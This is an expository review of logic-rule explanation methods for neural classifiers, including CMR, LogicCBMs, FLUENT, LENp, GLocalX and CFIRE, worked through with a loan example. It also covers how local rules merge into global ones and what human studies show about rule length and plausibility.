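DCR also has no fixed list of rules that a person could read before using the model. To describe a class, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules for the training data and join them with OR, but a new input can still get a rule not in the collection. Each concept can appear as it is, negated or not at all, so ten concepts allow 3^10 = 59,049 rules per class. Two inputs with the same concept values can get different rules because their embeddings differ. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the collected rule may not match the model's reasoning exactly.

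### Choosing from a rulebook

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) restricts the network to a limited set of rules, which it learns during training. The paper's model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), has a rulebook for each class, with at most three rules per bird species, for example. A rule treats each concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. For each input, a neural network called the selector chooses a rule, and the model predicts the class if the input's concepts satisfy that rule.

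Suppose that the rulebook for loan approval contains a AND b and a AND c. For applicant 110, the selector could choose either:

| Rule chosen for applicant 110 | True of the applicant? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | yes | approve |
| a AND c | no | refuse |

The rulebook therefore shows which conditions are necessary for approval, but not which are sufficient. Both rules require a verified income, so anyone can check in advance that the bank will never approve an applicant without one. But an applicant who fits a AND b might still be refused, because the selector might choose the other rule.

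Checks like this can reveal faults. Debot and colleagues trained CMR on photographs of celebrities with twelve concepts, and verified that it never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Under its published rules for "male", the model will also practically never classify a bald person as male. One of the three rules requires the person to be bald and have both blond and brown hair, and the other two require the person not to be bald.

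### How the selector can bypass the rules

The rulebook explains little if the prediction depends mostly on which rule the selector picks. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can make any prediction with only three rules: an empty rule, which is always true; a rule that requires every concept; and a rule that forbids every concept. The selector can pick the empty rule to predict the class, or a rule that is false for the input to reject it, and the concepts then explain nothing about the prediction.

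Some of the learned rulebooks come close to this. For restaurant reviews, the rulebooks for "positive" and "negative" both contain the empty rule, so neither sets a necessary condition. When Debot and colleagues gave the celebrity model only one concept, "5 o'clock shadow", its accuracy stayed high. Its rulebook for black hair contained only the empty rule, "5 o'clock shadow" and "no 5 o'clock shadow". Debot and colleagues agree that these rules are not meaningful.

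To get more informative rules, they added a term to the training objective that rewards rules for resembling the inputs they apply to. When the selector chooses a rule for a member of the class, each concept contributes a factor:

- 1 if the rule contains the literal that is true of the input
- 0.5 if the rule treats the concept as irrelevant
- 0 if the rule contains the opposite literal

This favours long rules. If the selector uses a rule only for applicant 111, a AND b AND c scores 1 and a AND b scores 0.5, even though c, the guarantor, is unnecessary. A literal drops out mainly when inputs with different values for that concept share a rule.

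Some of the resulting rules are very long. The rule for the sooty albatross is a full conjunction of the 112 bird concepts, requiring 19 and forbidding the other 93. For coloured pictures of digits, CMR correctly learned that colour doesn't affect whether a number is even, but each rule still has ten literals for the digits, as the entropy-based network's rules do.

CMR was more accurate than DCR in these experiments, and usually came close to a network without concepts:

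| Data | CMR | DCR | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 97.3% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| Celebrity photographs | 63.2% | 35.7% | 65.3% |
| Ten bird species | 60.1% | 50.0% | 64.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.1% | 67.3% | 88.7% |

The figures for birds are areas under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance. All the concept-based models used concept values rounded to 0 or 1, so that the exact scores couldn't carry extra information.

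*CLMN*, the language-model design that uses networks like DCR's, has a similar problem. Its developers expect a classifier based only on the learned rules to perform badly, because it would ignore much of the information in the text. This helps explain why designers are tempted to let a neural network do more than evaluate a rule.

### Logic gates between concepts and classes

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the classes. Each gate combines two concepts, and training chooses among all 16 logical functions of two inputs, including AND, OR and XOR. Ordinary training methods can make this choice because each function has an arithmetic version. For concept scores a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab.

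XOR gates can make rules look shorter. DCR needs four literals to write (NOT c1 AND c2) OR (c1 AND NOT c2), which a LogicCBM writes as c1 XOR c2. Both have the same DNF, so only the notation is shorter, and this helps only readers who understand XOR.

The extra functions do improve accuracy. On the bird photographs, a LogicCBM reached 81.1%, compared with 75.2% for a standard model that adds up weighted concept scores. When Vemuri and colleagues allowed only eight simpler functions, including AND and OR but not XOR, accuracy fell to 63.3%. In a separate test with the correct bird attributes as input, the LogicCBM reached 64% and the psi network 51%.

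But a LogicCBM does not predict a class from a single rule. It adds up the outputs of all the gates, each with its own weight:

class score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

The bird model has 250 gates. A reader can look at the ones with the highest weights. In a model of scenes, for example, one such gate for a beach house is "has a railing OR is used for reading". But like a list of feature scores, this doesn't show which combinations are enough for the prediction.

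A gate's function can also change with the input. The gate multiplies the output of each of the 16 functions by a learned weight and passes on the largest result. For example, a gate for long employment and guarantor might give AND a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4. If both concepts are true, AND gives 0.6 and OR gives 0.4, so the gate acts as AND. If only one is true, AND gives 0 and OR still gives 0.4, so the gate acts as OR. Vemuri and colleagues describe the logic of a scene class by averaging the strongest functions over its pictures. The weights are known in advance, but a label such as "AND" is reliable only if one function dominates.

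### Rules written by experts

Another way to get readable rules is to have experts write them, as in FLUENT, a method described in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026). For example, the rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body or dense hair on the hind legs. Unlike the other designs in this section, FLUENT explains a classifier after training.

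Separate detectors predict which concepts are in the picture. FLUENT then scores every expert rule based on how often the classifier gives the predicted label to members of the rule's class, how reliable each detector is, and how common each concept is. It chooses the rule with the highest score. For each required concept, it highlights part of the picture. For each forbidden concept, it shows a different picture that contains that concept.

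The score can favour a rule merely because it is short. It uses only the detectors for the concepts in the rule, and each detector multiplies the score by a number below 1. Suppose that every concept occurs half the time and every detector is right 90% of the time. A literal that agrees with its detector then contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and one that disagrees contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A rule with five literals that all agree scores 0.018. A rule with two literals, one of which disagrees, scores 0.023, so it ranks higher if the classifier's label favours neither rule. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

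The team tested FLUENT with 12 image models on artificial pictures and photographs of bees. With the best model for each dataset, it chose the correct rule for 96.7% of the artificial pictures and 98.2% of the bee photographs. With the worst model, it did so for 43.8% of the bee photographs. The bee results are weak evidence because the team used the same test pictures to estimate the detectors' reliability, and took the correct concepts from the bee's class without checking whether each one was visible in the picture.

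Mirhaji and colleagues point out that the rules don't show how the classifier reached its prediction. One classifier labelled only 39.0% of the artificial pictures correctly, while the rules FLUENT chose gave the correct class for 85.3%. In many cases, the rule therefore belonged to a different class from the one the classifier predicted, so it could not explain that prediction. On the bees, the chosen rules were less accurate than the classifier for all 12 models.

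### Can a person read the rule in advance?

A bank or a regulator may want to inspect all the possible rules before anyone uses a model. The five designs differ in how far they allow this:

| Design | Is the local rule part of a global rule that a person can read in advance? |
|---|---|
| SST | No. The network marks a new set of features for each input. |
| DCR | No. A collection of past rules may not include the next one. |
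| CMR | Yes, but the selector decides which rule applies. |
| LogicCBM | Only in part. The gates and weights are fixed, but the model has no single rule for each prediction. |
| FLUENT | Yes, but the rules describe the experts' criteria and not the classifier. |

An entropy-based LEN also allows only partial inspection, because a new input can get a local rule that the class rule does not cover.

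## What is gained and lost when rules for single inputs are merged into a global rule?

Merging replaces hundreds or thousands of local rules with a few lines that a person can check at once. The merged rule is wrong about some inputs, often rare ones, because merging drops conjunctions that cover few cases. The loss varies by dataset. The entropy-based network's class rules have a fidelity of 99.9% on bird photographs but only 79.1% on intensive-care patients.

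### Which conjunctions stay

Barbiero and colleagues merge local rules in four steps:

1. Count how many inputs each conjunction covers.
2. Rank the conjunctions from most to least common.
3. Add them to the class rule one at a time, as long as the rule's accuracy on separate validation data improves.
4. Simplify the result.

Suppose that the bank with the loan model a AND (b OR c) has validation data on 100 applicants: 40 like applicant 111, 20 like 110, 10 like 101, 10 like 100, and 20 without a verified income. The bank approves the first 70 and refuses the other 30. The class rule then grows as follows:

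| Conjunction added | Applicants it covers | Accuracy of the rule so far |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 30% |
| a AND b AND c | 40 | 70% |
| a AND b AND NOT c | 20 | 90% |
| a AND NOT b AND c | 10 | 100% |

The procedure keeps all three conjunctions here because the validation data include every kind of approved applicant. If only one applicant in 1,000 resembled 101, a validation set of 100 would have a 90% chance of containing none of them. The procedure would then leave out the third conjunction because it would bring no improvement. The resulting rule, a AND b, would match the bank's decisions on 99.9% of applicants but be wrong about every applicant like 101.

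Ciravegna and colleagues see leaving out uncommon conjunctions as an advantage, because some come from outliers and would make the global rule overfit. But we can't tell from a count alone whether a conjunction comes from an outlier or from a rare applicant whom the model treats consistently.

A fixed limit on the number of conjunctions can exclude common cases too. The entropy-based network's rule for even numbers needs one conjunction for each of the five even digits. With PyTorch Explain's default limit of three, the rule would miss two of those digits.

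### Simplifying the three loan conjunctions

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm shortens the rule without changing its meaning. For the three loan conjunctions it works like this:

1. Write each conjunction as a row of digits and group the rows by their number of 1s. Rows 110 and 101 have two, and row 111 has three.
2. Compare rows from neighbouring groups. If two rows differ in one position, merge them and put a dash there. Rows 110 and 111 become 11–, and rows 101 and 111 become 1–1.
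3. Try to merge the new rows in the same way. This fails for 11– and 1–1 because their dashes are in different positions.
4. Choose the fewest merged rows that cover all the original ones. Only 11– covers 110 and only 1–1 covers 101, so the rule needs both.

The row 11– means a AND b, and 1–1 means a AND c, so the simplified rule is (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which has four literals. The algorithm can use row 111 twice because repeating a conjunction in an OR has no effect.

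The result depends on which rows were selected. Without row 111, the remaining conjunctions can't be merged, and the rule is (a AND b AND NOT c) OR (a AND NOT b AND c). This has six literals, so leaving out a conjunction makes the rule both less faithful and longer than the complete one.

Ciravegna and colleagues also consider merging the rules of all classes into one formula for the whole input space. For the loan model, joining the rules for approval and refusal with OR gives a formula that is true of every applicant, so it explains nothing. For the digits, joining the full conjunctions for odd and even numbers gives "exactly one digit is present", which is true of the data but doesn't explain how the network tells odd from even. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that such formulas may be of little use and suggest rewriting them as an AND of ORs, so that each part is a separate statement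 about all inputs, but this can make a formula exponentially longer.

### Searching every combination

LENp replaces the one-at-a-time selection with an exhaustive search. It takes the k most common local rules, joins every subset of them with OR, and keeps the subset with the highest validation accuracy. The search tests 2^k subsets, which is 8 when k is 3 and 1,024 when k is 10. Jain and colleagues normally keep k between 3 and 10, and acknowledge that the search becomes intractable for larger values.

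The search adds little if the local rules are full conjunctions. Each input fits exactly one full conjunction, so adding one changes the accuracy by the same amount whatever else is in the rule. Going down the list, adding each conjunction that raises accuracy and skipping the rest, therefore finds the most accurate subset. Stopping at the first conjunction that doesn't raise accuracy could miss a useful one further down.

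LENp's shortened rules can overlap, and then the order matters. When the loan model gives only yes/no outputs, LENp's rules for applicants 111, 110 and 101 are a, a AND b, and a AND c. With the same 100 applicants as before, the possible class rules have these accuracies:

| Class rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| no conjunctions | 30% |
| a, alone or with either or both of the others | 90% |
| a AND b | 90% |
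| a AND c | 80% |
| (a AND b) OR (a AND c) | 100% |

The one-at-a-time method starts with a, the most common local rule. Neither of the others improves on it, because a already covers everyone they cover. The method therefore returns a, which is wrong about the ten applicants like 100. The exhaustive search finds the correct rule, which corrects the flip test's mistake about applicant 111 in the class rule, but applicant 111 still receives the faulty local explanation.

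Both methods optimise accuracy, which can differ from fidelity to the model. If the validation labels are the correct answers rather than the model's outputs, the search can select a rule that corrects the model's mistakes instead of one that reproduces them.

### Finding a planted fault

A global rule can reveal that a model relies on something it should ignore. Jain and colleagues tested this by planting two meaningless features in Stack Overflow questions. In the training data, each feature had a 30% chance of appearing in a question tagged "C#" and 5% in other questions. In the test data, the chance was 5% for all tags. A model that associated the features with C# would therefore do worse on the test data, and Jain and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.03 between its validation and test scores.

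In a second setting, they raised the 30% to 35% and the required gap to 0.05, so that the model would rely more on the planted features. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each method's global explanation revealed the fault:

| Method | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| LENp | 80% | 95% |
| Original LEN | 10% | 55% |
| SP-LIME, with feature values sorted into bins | 5% | 25% |
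| SP-LIME, with the original feature values | 0% | 0% |

SP-LIME explains a model by presenting LIME's feature scores for a selection of inputs. LENp beats the original LEN by 16 runs to 2 in the first setting and 19 to 11 in the second, a lead too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The test doesn't show which part of LENp is responsible, because LENp changes both the local rules and the way they merge. The two changes are probably more effective together. In the first setting, about half of the C# questions contain neither planted feature (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, if Jain and colleagues added them independently). The most common full conjunctions would then include the planted features only as absences, which are easy to overlook. The flip test removes those absences. It also makes many different conjunctions identical, so a short rule containing a planted feature can become common enough to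 enter the search.

Jain and colleagues don't define when an explanation counts as revealing the fault. This matters because LENp only removes literals. If both methods used the same trained network, any planted feature in a LENp rule was also in the original local rules, at least as an absence. The original LEN's low score therefore suggests that either absences did not count or merging removed them.

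### Length, accuracy and fidelity

The drawbacks of merging are clearest on MIMIC-II, an intensive-care dataset where the task is to predict whether a patient will recover. The figures for the entropy-based network come from a paper by Barbiero and colleagues, and the others from one by Ciravegna and colleagues.

| Method | Literals in the rule | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the rule | Fidelity |
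|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu network | 15.8 | 80.0% | 71.8% | 88.37% |
| ReLU network | 39.5 | 80.1% | 70.3% | 75.62% |
| Psi network | 20.6 | 77.2% | 49.5% | 51.63% |
| Decision tree | 66.6 | 77.5% | 69.2% | 100% |
| Bayesian rule lists | 57.7 | 76.4% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Entropy-based network | 3.50 | 79.1% | 66.9% | 79.11% |

The two accuracy columns use different scales, so the drop from one to the other doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by merging rules. Barbiero and colleagues score rules by F1, averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a rule's positive predictions that are correct with the share of the class that the rule identifies. A decision tree makes its predictions with its own rules, so the rules can't be less accurate than the tree, yet they score 8 points lower.

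Fidelity is a better measure. The mu network's rules disagree with the network on about one patient in nine, the entropy-based network's on one in five and the ReLU network's on one in four. The entropy-based network's rules have 12 fewer literals than the mu network's, but their fidelity is 9 percentage points lower. The ReLU network has the longest rules of the four neural designs but lower fidelity than both, so longer rules aren't necessarily more faithful.

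Part of the reason may be that some of the ReLU network's local rules are too short to guarantee the prediction. For example, the rule for loan applicant 111 is the single literal a, which means the applicant has a verified income. Once this rule is joined to others with OR, it applies to every applicant with a verified income, including those the bank refuses.

The costs are smaller on the other datasets. Each cell gives the number of literals and then the fidelity:

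| Method | Democracies | Digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu network | 9.1; 94.7% | 80.5; 99.8% | 14.7; 95.2% |
| ReLU network | 18.4; 96.4% | 73.3; 99.9% | 60.6; 89.3% |
| Entropy-based network | 3.1; 90.9% | 50.0; 99.6% | 3.7; 99.9% |

The entropy-based network's bird rules are the shortest and the most faithful. In the bird data, the developers gave all birds of a species largely the same attributes, so a few conjunctions can describe a species almost completely. Patients who die in intensive care have less in common, so short rules describe them less completely.

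Fidelity can also drop before merging if a LEN imitates another model. When Ciravegna and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate a black-box model on MIMIC-II, the network matched the model's predictions 80.0% of the time, and its class rules matched them 74.1% of the time. For the mu network, they report 79.4% for the network and 88.37% for its rules. Rules can in principle imitate a model better than the network they come from, but the 88.37% is identical to the fidelity in their main experiment, so it may not be a separate measurement.

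### A patient whom neither rule fits

The entropy-based network's two published rules for MIMIC-II have three literals each:

- **recovers** ↔ NOT liver disease AND NOT stroke AND NOT cancer
- **does not recover** ↔ cancer OR (high age AND NOT normal intravenous fluids on day one)

Neither rule applies to a stroke patient who doesn't have cancer and is not in the high age band. The stroke rules out the first rule, and the second requires either cancer or the high age band.

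Because of the double arrows, the rules place this patient in neither class. As long as the network assigns each patient to one class, one of the rules must be wrong about this patient. The first is wrong if the network predicts recovery, and the second is wrong if it predicts death.

Other patients fit both rules, such as an elderly patient with abnormal fluids but no liver disease, stroke or cancer. A doctor who read only the first rule would expect the network to predict recovery, and a doctor who read only the second would expect the opposite.

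The rules for democracies contradict each other in the same way. A country counts as an electoral democracy if it has fair elections, elected officials and civil society participation. It counts as a non-democracy if it lacks any of these or if access to power is unequal. A country with all three but unequal access to power fits both rules.

These contradictions are possible because the network selects concepts separately for each class, Barbiero and colleagues build each class rule from its own truth table, and no step compares the finished rules. A local rule may contain unnecessary literals, but it starts from the network's actual prediction for the patient, so it can't place that patient in both classes or neither.

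### GLocalX: merging rules in pairs

Setzu and colleagues designed GLocalX to merge rules from any local method, and tested it with rules from LORE. It starts with one rule per input and merges them step by step:

1. Find the two sets of rules that cover the most similar groups of records. At first, each set contains one rule.
2. If two rules cover the same record and have the same outcome, *join* them into a more general rule.
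3. If they have different outcomes, *cut* the less faithful rule back so that it no longer overlaps with the other.
4. Keep the merged set only if it improves a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules.
5. Repeat until no merge improves the score, then discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

The join keeps only the features that both rules use. Joining a AND b with a AND c therefore gives the rule a, which misclassifies loan applicant 100. Step 4 can reject this merge only if the batch of records GLocalX uses for the comparison contains enough such applicants.

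The cut can remove too much. Suppose one rule accepts managers over 20 who ask for more than 8,000, and a more faithful rule refuses managers over 25 who ask for more than 10,000. The rules conflict only for managers who are over 25 and ask for more than 10,000. But GLocalX cuts each feature separately, so the first rule now covers only ages 20 to 25 and amounts from 8,000 to 10,000. A 22-year-old manager who asks for 20,000 then fits neither rule. GLocalX gives uncovered records like this one the majority outcome.

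Despite these losses, GLocalX usually imitated the original model better than the complete collection of local rules did. The table shows the number of rules and their fidelity on new records:

| Data and model | All local rules | GLocalX | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, random forest | 1,515; 65.8% | 6; 87.0% | 30; 88.6% |
| Reoffending, neural network | 1,515; 62.7% | 3; 75.9% | 30; 78.0% |
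| Income, neural network | 6,838; 88.0% | 5; 91.2% | 28; 90.8% |
| Tax evasion, random forest | 2,013; 79.4% | 26; 85.4% | 28; 83.6% |

LORE fits each local rule to the neighbourhood of one record, so the rule may be wrong elsewhere. In a collection of 1,515 rules, many will apply to a new record and some will contradict each other. Merging and filtering remove part of this noise. For the random forest on the reoffending data, a stricter filter reduced the rules from 27 to 6 and raised fidelity from 82.9% to 87.4%.

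A small decision tree trained directly on the model's predictions did about as well as GLocalX, though it used more rules in every comparison. A short global explanation therefore doesn't have to be built from local rules. Setzu and colleagues warn that the global rules can be less accurate about an individual than the local ones.

Even a set of six rules can contain unnecessary ones. For the reoffending data, one published rule predicts reoffending for anyone with past prison time below 8. Two others predict the same outcome for people who meet this condition and also have few prior offences. These two rules cover nobody new, and can affect a prediction only when rules conflict, because GLocalX then follows the most accurate rule that applies.

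### CFIRE: merging through shared features

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, start from feature scores instead of local rules. Their method builds a rule for each class as follows:

1. Score the features of every input with a method such as LIME or SHAP, and keep those with more than 1% of the total absolute score.
2. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of the class. Keep a set only if adding any other feature would reduce the number of inputs it applies to.
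3. For each set, find the smallest range of values on each feature that includes all of those inputs. Together, the ranges form a box.
4. If a box also contains inputs from other classes, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes.
5. Choose boxes one at a time, preferring those that cover the most remaining inputs, until the whole class is covered. Join them with OR.

Each box is a set of conditions joined by AND. For example, one class in a blood-donation dataset received a single box, "recency between 1 and 4 AND amount between 1,250 and 8,500".

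Unneeded literals can return in step 4. With SHAP scores on the loan model, all three concepts are important for every approved applicant. The smallest box around applicants 111, 110 and 101 requires only a verified income, so it also contains the refused applicant 100. A decision tree that tests long employment first would then bring back the misleading NOT b, as in LORE.

Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets and compared CFIRE with Anchors. They gave Anchors either the same number of rules as CFIRE or as many as it needed to cover the inputs as fully as possible. The table gives the average number of conjunctions and the F1 score, measured against the network's predictions:

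| Data | CFIRE | Anchors, same limit | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.3; 0.88 | 3.3; 0.70 | 12.9; 0.93 |
| Home-equity credit | 14.0; 0.86 | 14.0; 0.56 | 68.5; 0.89 |
| Spam | 9.2; 0.87 | 8.7; 0.45 | 21.7; 0.76 |
| Wine | 4.3; 0.66 | 4.3; 0.50 | 10.4; 0.87 |

With a short list of rules, CFIRE does better than the limited version of Anchors because it chooses boxes to cover the class, while limited Anchors chooses the most precise rules. Without the limit, Anchors had a higher F1 score than CFIRE on 8 of the 14 datasets but used up to several times as many rules.

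CFIRE's boxes never extend beyond the observed values, so a new input just outside every box gets no rule. On the wine data, CFIRE's precision was 0.85 but its F1 score was only 0.66, because the rules were usually right when they applied but missed many inputs. CFIRE had only about a dozen wines per class from which to draw the boxes.

### Rules for graph networks

Graph neural networks have no named concepts, so a method has to build concepts from local explanations before it can form rules. Azzolin and colleagues' GLGExplainer first uses a local method to highlight the part of each graph that mattered most to the prediction. A second network groups similar parts around a few learned examples, called prototypes, and each group becomes a concept. An entropy-based LEN then learns to predict the original network's output from these concepts, and its rules for each class are the global explanation.

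| Data | Concepts | Alternatives in the two class rules | Fidelity on new graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs with houses, grids and wheels | 6 | 5 and 9 | 96% |
| Molecules that may cause mutations | 2 | 2 and 1 | 81% |
| Contacts between hospital staff and patients | 4 | 3 and 1 | 85% |

The molecule rules are extremely short, partly because the grouping discarded most of the detail. One of the two concepts is a nitro group (NO2), a known sign that a molecule causes mutations, and the other is labelled "others". The rule for harmless molecules is therefore just "others", which gives a chemist almost no information about them. The rules are also wrong about the network's prediction for nearly one molecule in five.

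Azzolin and colleagues also show how much rounding can reduce fidelity. During training, GLGExplainer assigns each highlighted part entirely to one concept, so the LEN receives only zeros and ones. When they allowed partial assignments instead, the LEN still imitated the graph network well, but the fidelity of its extracted rules fell by more than half. The LEN had learned to use the exact scores, which a rule can't express when each of its concepts is either true or false.

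On the artificial graphs, merging preserved a rare case that revealed an error in the graph network. Graphs with all three shapes belong to class 0, but the network put them all in class 1. The global rule for class 1 included this combination, so it reproduced the network's mistake. These graphs were rare in the training data and absent from the test data, so test accuracy alone would not have exposed the error.

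## Do people understand and use shorter rules better?

People usually work faster with shorter rules, but there is only weak evidence that they make fewer mistakes, and they sometimes find longer rules more convincing. A loan applicant, for example, may read a rule quickly and believe it but still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it.

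### The LENp survey

Jain and colleagues surveyed 26 students and researchers, of whom 13 had experience in machine learning, 10 in computer science and 3 in neither. They labelled LIME "Explainer A" and LENp "Explainer B" on the form, and gave participants three tasks with each explainer.

In the first task, which used local explanations, respondents saw a question that the model had tagged "python", along with a LIME bar chart and a LENp rule of five literals. They rated how easily they could understand the prediction from each, on a scale from 1 to 5. LIME's average was slightly higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the two were about equal.

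The other two tasks used global explanations. In one, respondents had to name the term that the classifier should ignore. Jain and colleagues had randomly inserted the word "add" into about half of the training questions tagged "C#", so the classifier wrongly learned to associate the word with the tag. In the other task, respondents had to choose the better of two classifiers, one of which had learned from noisier data.

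| Task | With LIME | With LENp |
|---|---|---|
| Find the term to ignore | 61.5% (16 people) | 84.6% (22 people) |
| Choose the more general classifier | 50.0% (13 people) | 73.1% (19 people) |

Respondents also rated LENp as easier to use for both of these tasks.

Each gap is six people. Everyone used both methods, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people succeeded with only one of them, and Jain and colleagues don't report that number. If six people succeeded only with LENp and nobody only with LIME, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance alone would be about 3%. With seven and one, the probability would be about 7%.

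The order of the form may also have helped LENp. LIME came first in every task, and both methods explained the same classifiers, so some respondents may have noticed "add" in LIME's charts and then looked for it in the rules.

LIME's global explanation consisted of five charts, each about a single question, while LENp's gave one formula for each tag. Respondents may have done better with LENp's formulas because each summarized a whole class, rather than because they were logical rules.

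The survey can't show whether shorter rules are better, because it didn't include the original LEN's rules or compare a long local rule with a short one. Participants also reported only how easy the local rule was to understand, and didn't have to use it to predict the model's answer to another question.

### The limit of nine terms

The limit of nine literals that Barbiero and colleagues set for lay readers comes from research into working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. Nine is the top of the range that Miller (1956) made famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*.

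The memory experiments that Miller reviewed tested recall. In one of them, participants heard a list at one item per second and then repeated it. They could recall about nine items if the list was made up of zeros and ones, but only about five if it was made up of short English words. A literal such as "NOT black throat" is more like one of these words than a zero or one. But someone who reads a rule has it in front of them and can check one literal at a time.

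Barbiero and colleagues also cite the psychologist Nelson Cowan, whose estimate is much lower. As *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* explains, Cowan proposed that people can hold about four *chunks*, or meaningful groups of items, in mind. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which participants could not silently rehearse a list. They recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a familiar pair.

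The choice of limit affects which methods' rules count as short enough. The Bayesian rule lists' rules for birds and the psi network's rules for democracies are within a limit of nine but exceed a limit of four. The entropy-based network's rules are within both limits except on the digits, where they exceed both.

A count of literals also ignores how people group them. Miller describes a psychologist who practised renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. A reader can similarly reduce the ten-literal rule for a picture of a 4 to "a four and no other digit". Ten unrelated facts about a bird's bill, wings and throat would be much harder to take in, although the number of literals is the same.

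Miller warned against treating every limit near seven as the same limit, and suspected that the number's recurrence was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Memory research makes it plausible that long rules are hard to remember, but it doesn't establish a maximum length for a written rule that people can look at as they use it.

### Experiments that varied the length

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured the effect of length directly. They invented aliens with individual tastes in food so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw an alien's circumstances, a recommended meal and a set of rules linking circumstances to foods, and decided whether the meal fitted the rules. A second version replaced the foods with medicines and the circumstances with symptoms.

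*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by largely the same team, added two tasks. In one, participants chose a suitable recommendation themselves, and in the other, they decided whether a change in the circumstances would alter the answer.

In the table, the first figure in a pair is for food and the second for medicines. The times come from correct answers only.

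| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the rule set | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Participants in the analysis | 88; 73 | 59; 69 |
| Extra time per line | 3.8 s; 3.3 s | 1.0 s; 1.2 s |
| Effect of more lines on accuracy | Slight fall, statistically clear only for medicines | No significant effect |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added about half a minute in the first study and less than ten seconds in the second. In both studies, participants also found longer rule sets less satisfying or harder to use. The second paper's text reports the effect of lines on time as significant only for food, but its results table shows it as significant only for medicines. The estimates for the two versions are similar, so the discrepancy matters little.

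The experiments may underestimate how many errors long rules cause. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, which encourages people to spend longer on a hard question instead of getting it wrong. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, and Lage and colleagues kept fewer than half of the 150 people they recruited for each version. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and others in which larger models did lead to more wrong answers, as well as slower answers and less confidence.

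The type of question made a bigger difference than the number of lines. Lage and colleagues found that participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a change than to choose a recommendation, and made more mistakes on the first task. A refused loan applicant is likely to ask about the effect of a change.

### Complexity that a count of literals misses

Some ways of shortening a rule make it slower to use. The loan rule a AND (b OR c) becomes shorter if the bank defines "backed" as "long employment or guarantor" and writes "verified income AND backed". When Lage and colleagues tested definitions of this kind, participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster if the full condition was inside the rule than if they had to look up a named concept. The team had expected the opposite, and suggests that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

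In *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz gives an example where definitions save far more space. In DNF, a rule for whether an even number of ten concepts are true needs 512 ANDs, and each further concept doubles that number. With intermediate concepts, the number of rules grows only in proportion to the number of concepts. Fürnkranz cautions that the shorter version is easier to understand only if each intermediate concept is easy to understand.

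Counting literals can also overstate how difficult a rule is. Verified income appears twice in the DNF version of the loan rule, (a AND b) OR (a AND c), so it is counted twice. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect on time when conditions appeared in more of the lines, although Narayanan and colleagues had found a delay of about two seconds per repetition.

### When longer rules are more convincing

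A rule can be short because it uses one distinctive feature. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' example, an animal with a trunk is an elephant. This rule distinguishes elephants from other animals but describes them poorly, because it omits their size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. Similarly, one rule learned from a dataset of mushrooms identifies 2,160 poisonous mushrooms by their foul smell alone, while another identifies 2,192 by five features of the veil, gills, ring, stalk and bruising. Neither rule includes any edible mushrooms, and Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer one more convincing.

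They tested this preference by showing online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that mostly applied to similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate. The workers chose the more plausible rule in each pair, without having to check whether it was correct. The experiment collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs. The table shows the correlation between length and preference, where a positive number means that people preferred longer rules:

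| Subject of the rules | Correlation | Correlation after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Road accidents by country | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | not reported |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Only the correlations for cities and mushrooms in the first column were statistically significant, and both showed a preference for longer rules. People did not clearly prefer shorter rules on any subject.

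The last column comes from a second experiment on whether people misread "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it makes the rule apply to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore added screening questions that participants could answer correctly only if they took "and" to mean that both conditions hold.

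With these questions, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Members of the public who are shown logical rules may misread them too. For example, a loan applicant who misreads "verified income AND long employment" might expect a loan with long employment alone, and shortening the rule would not correct that mistake.

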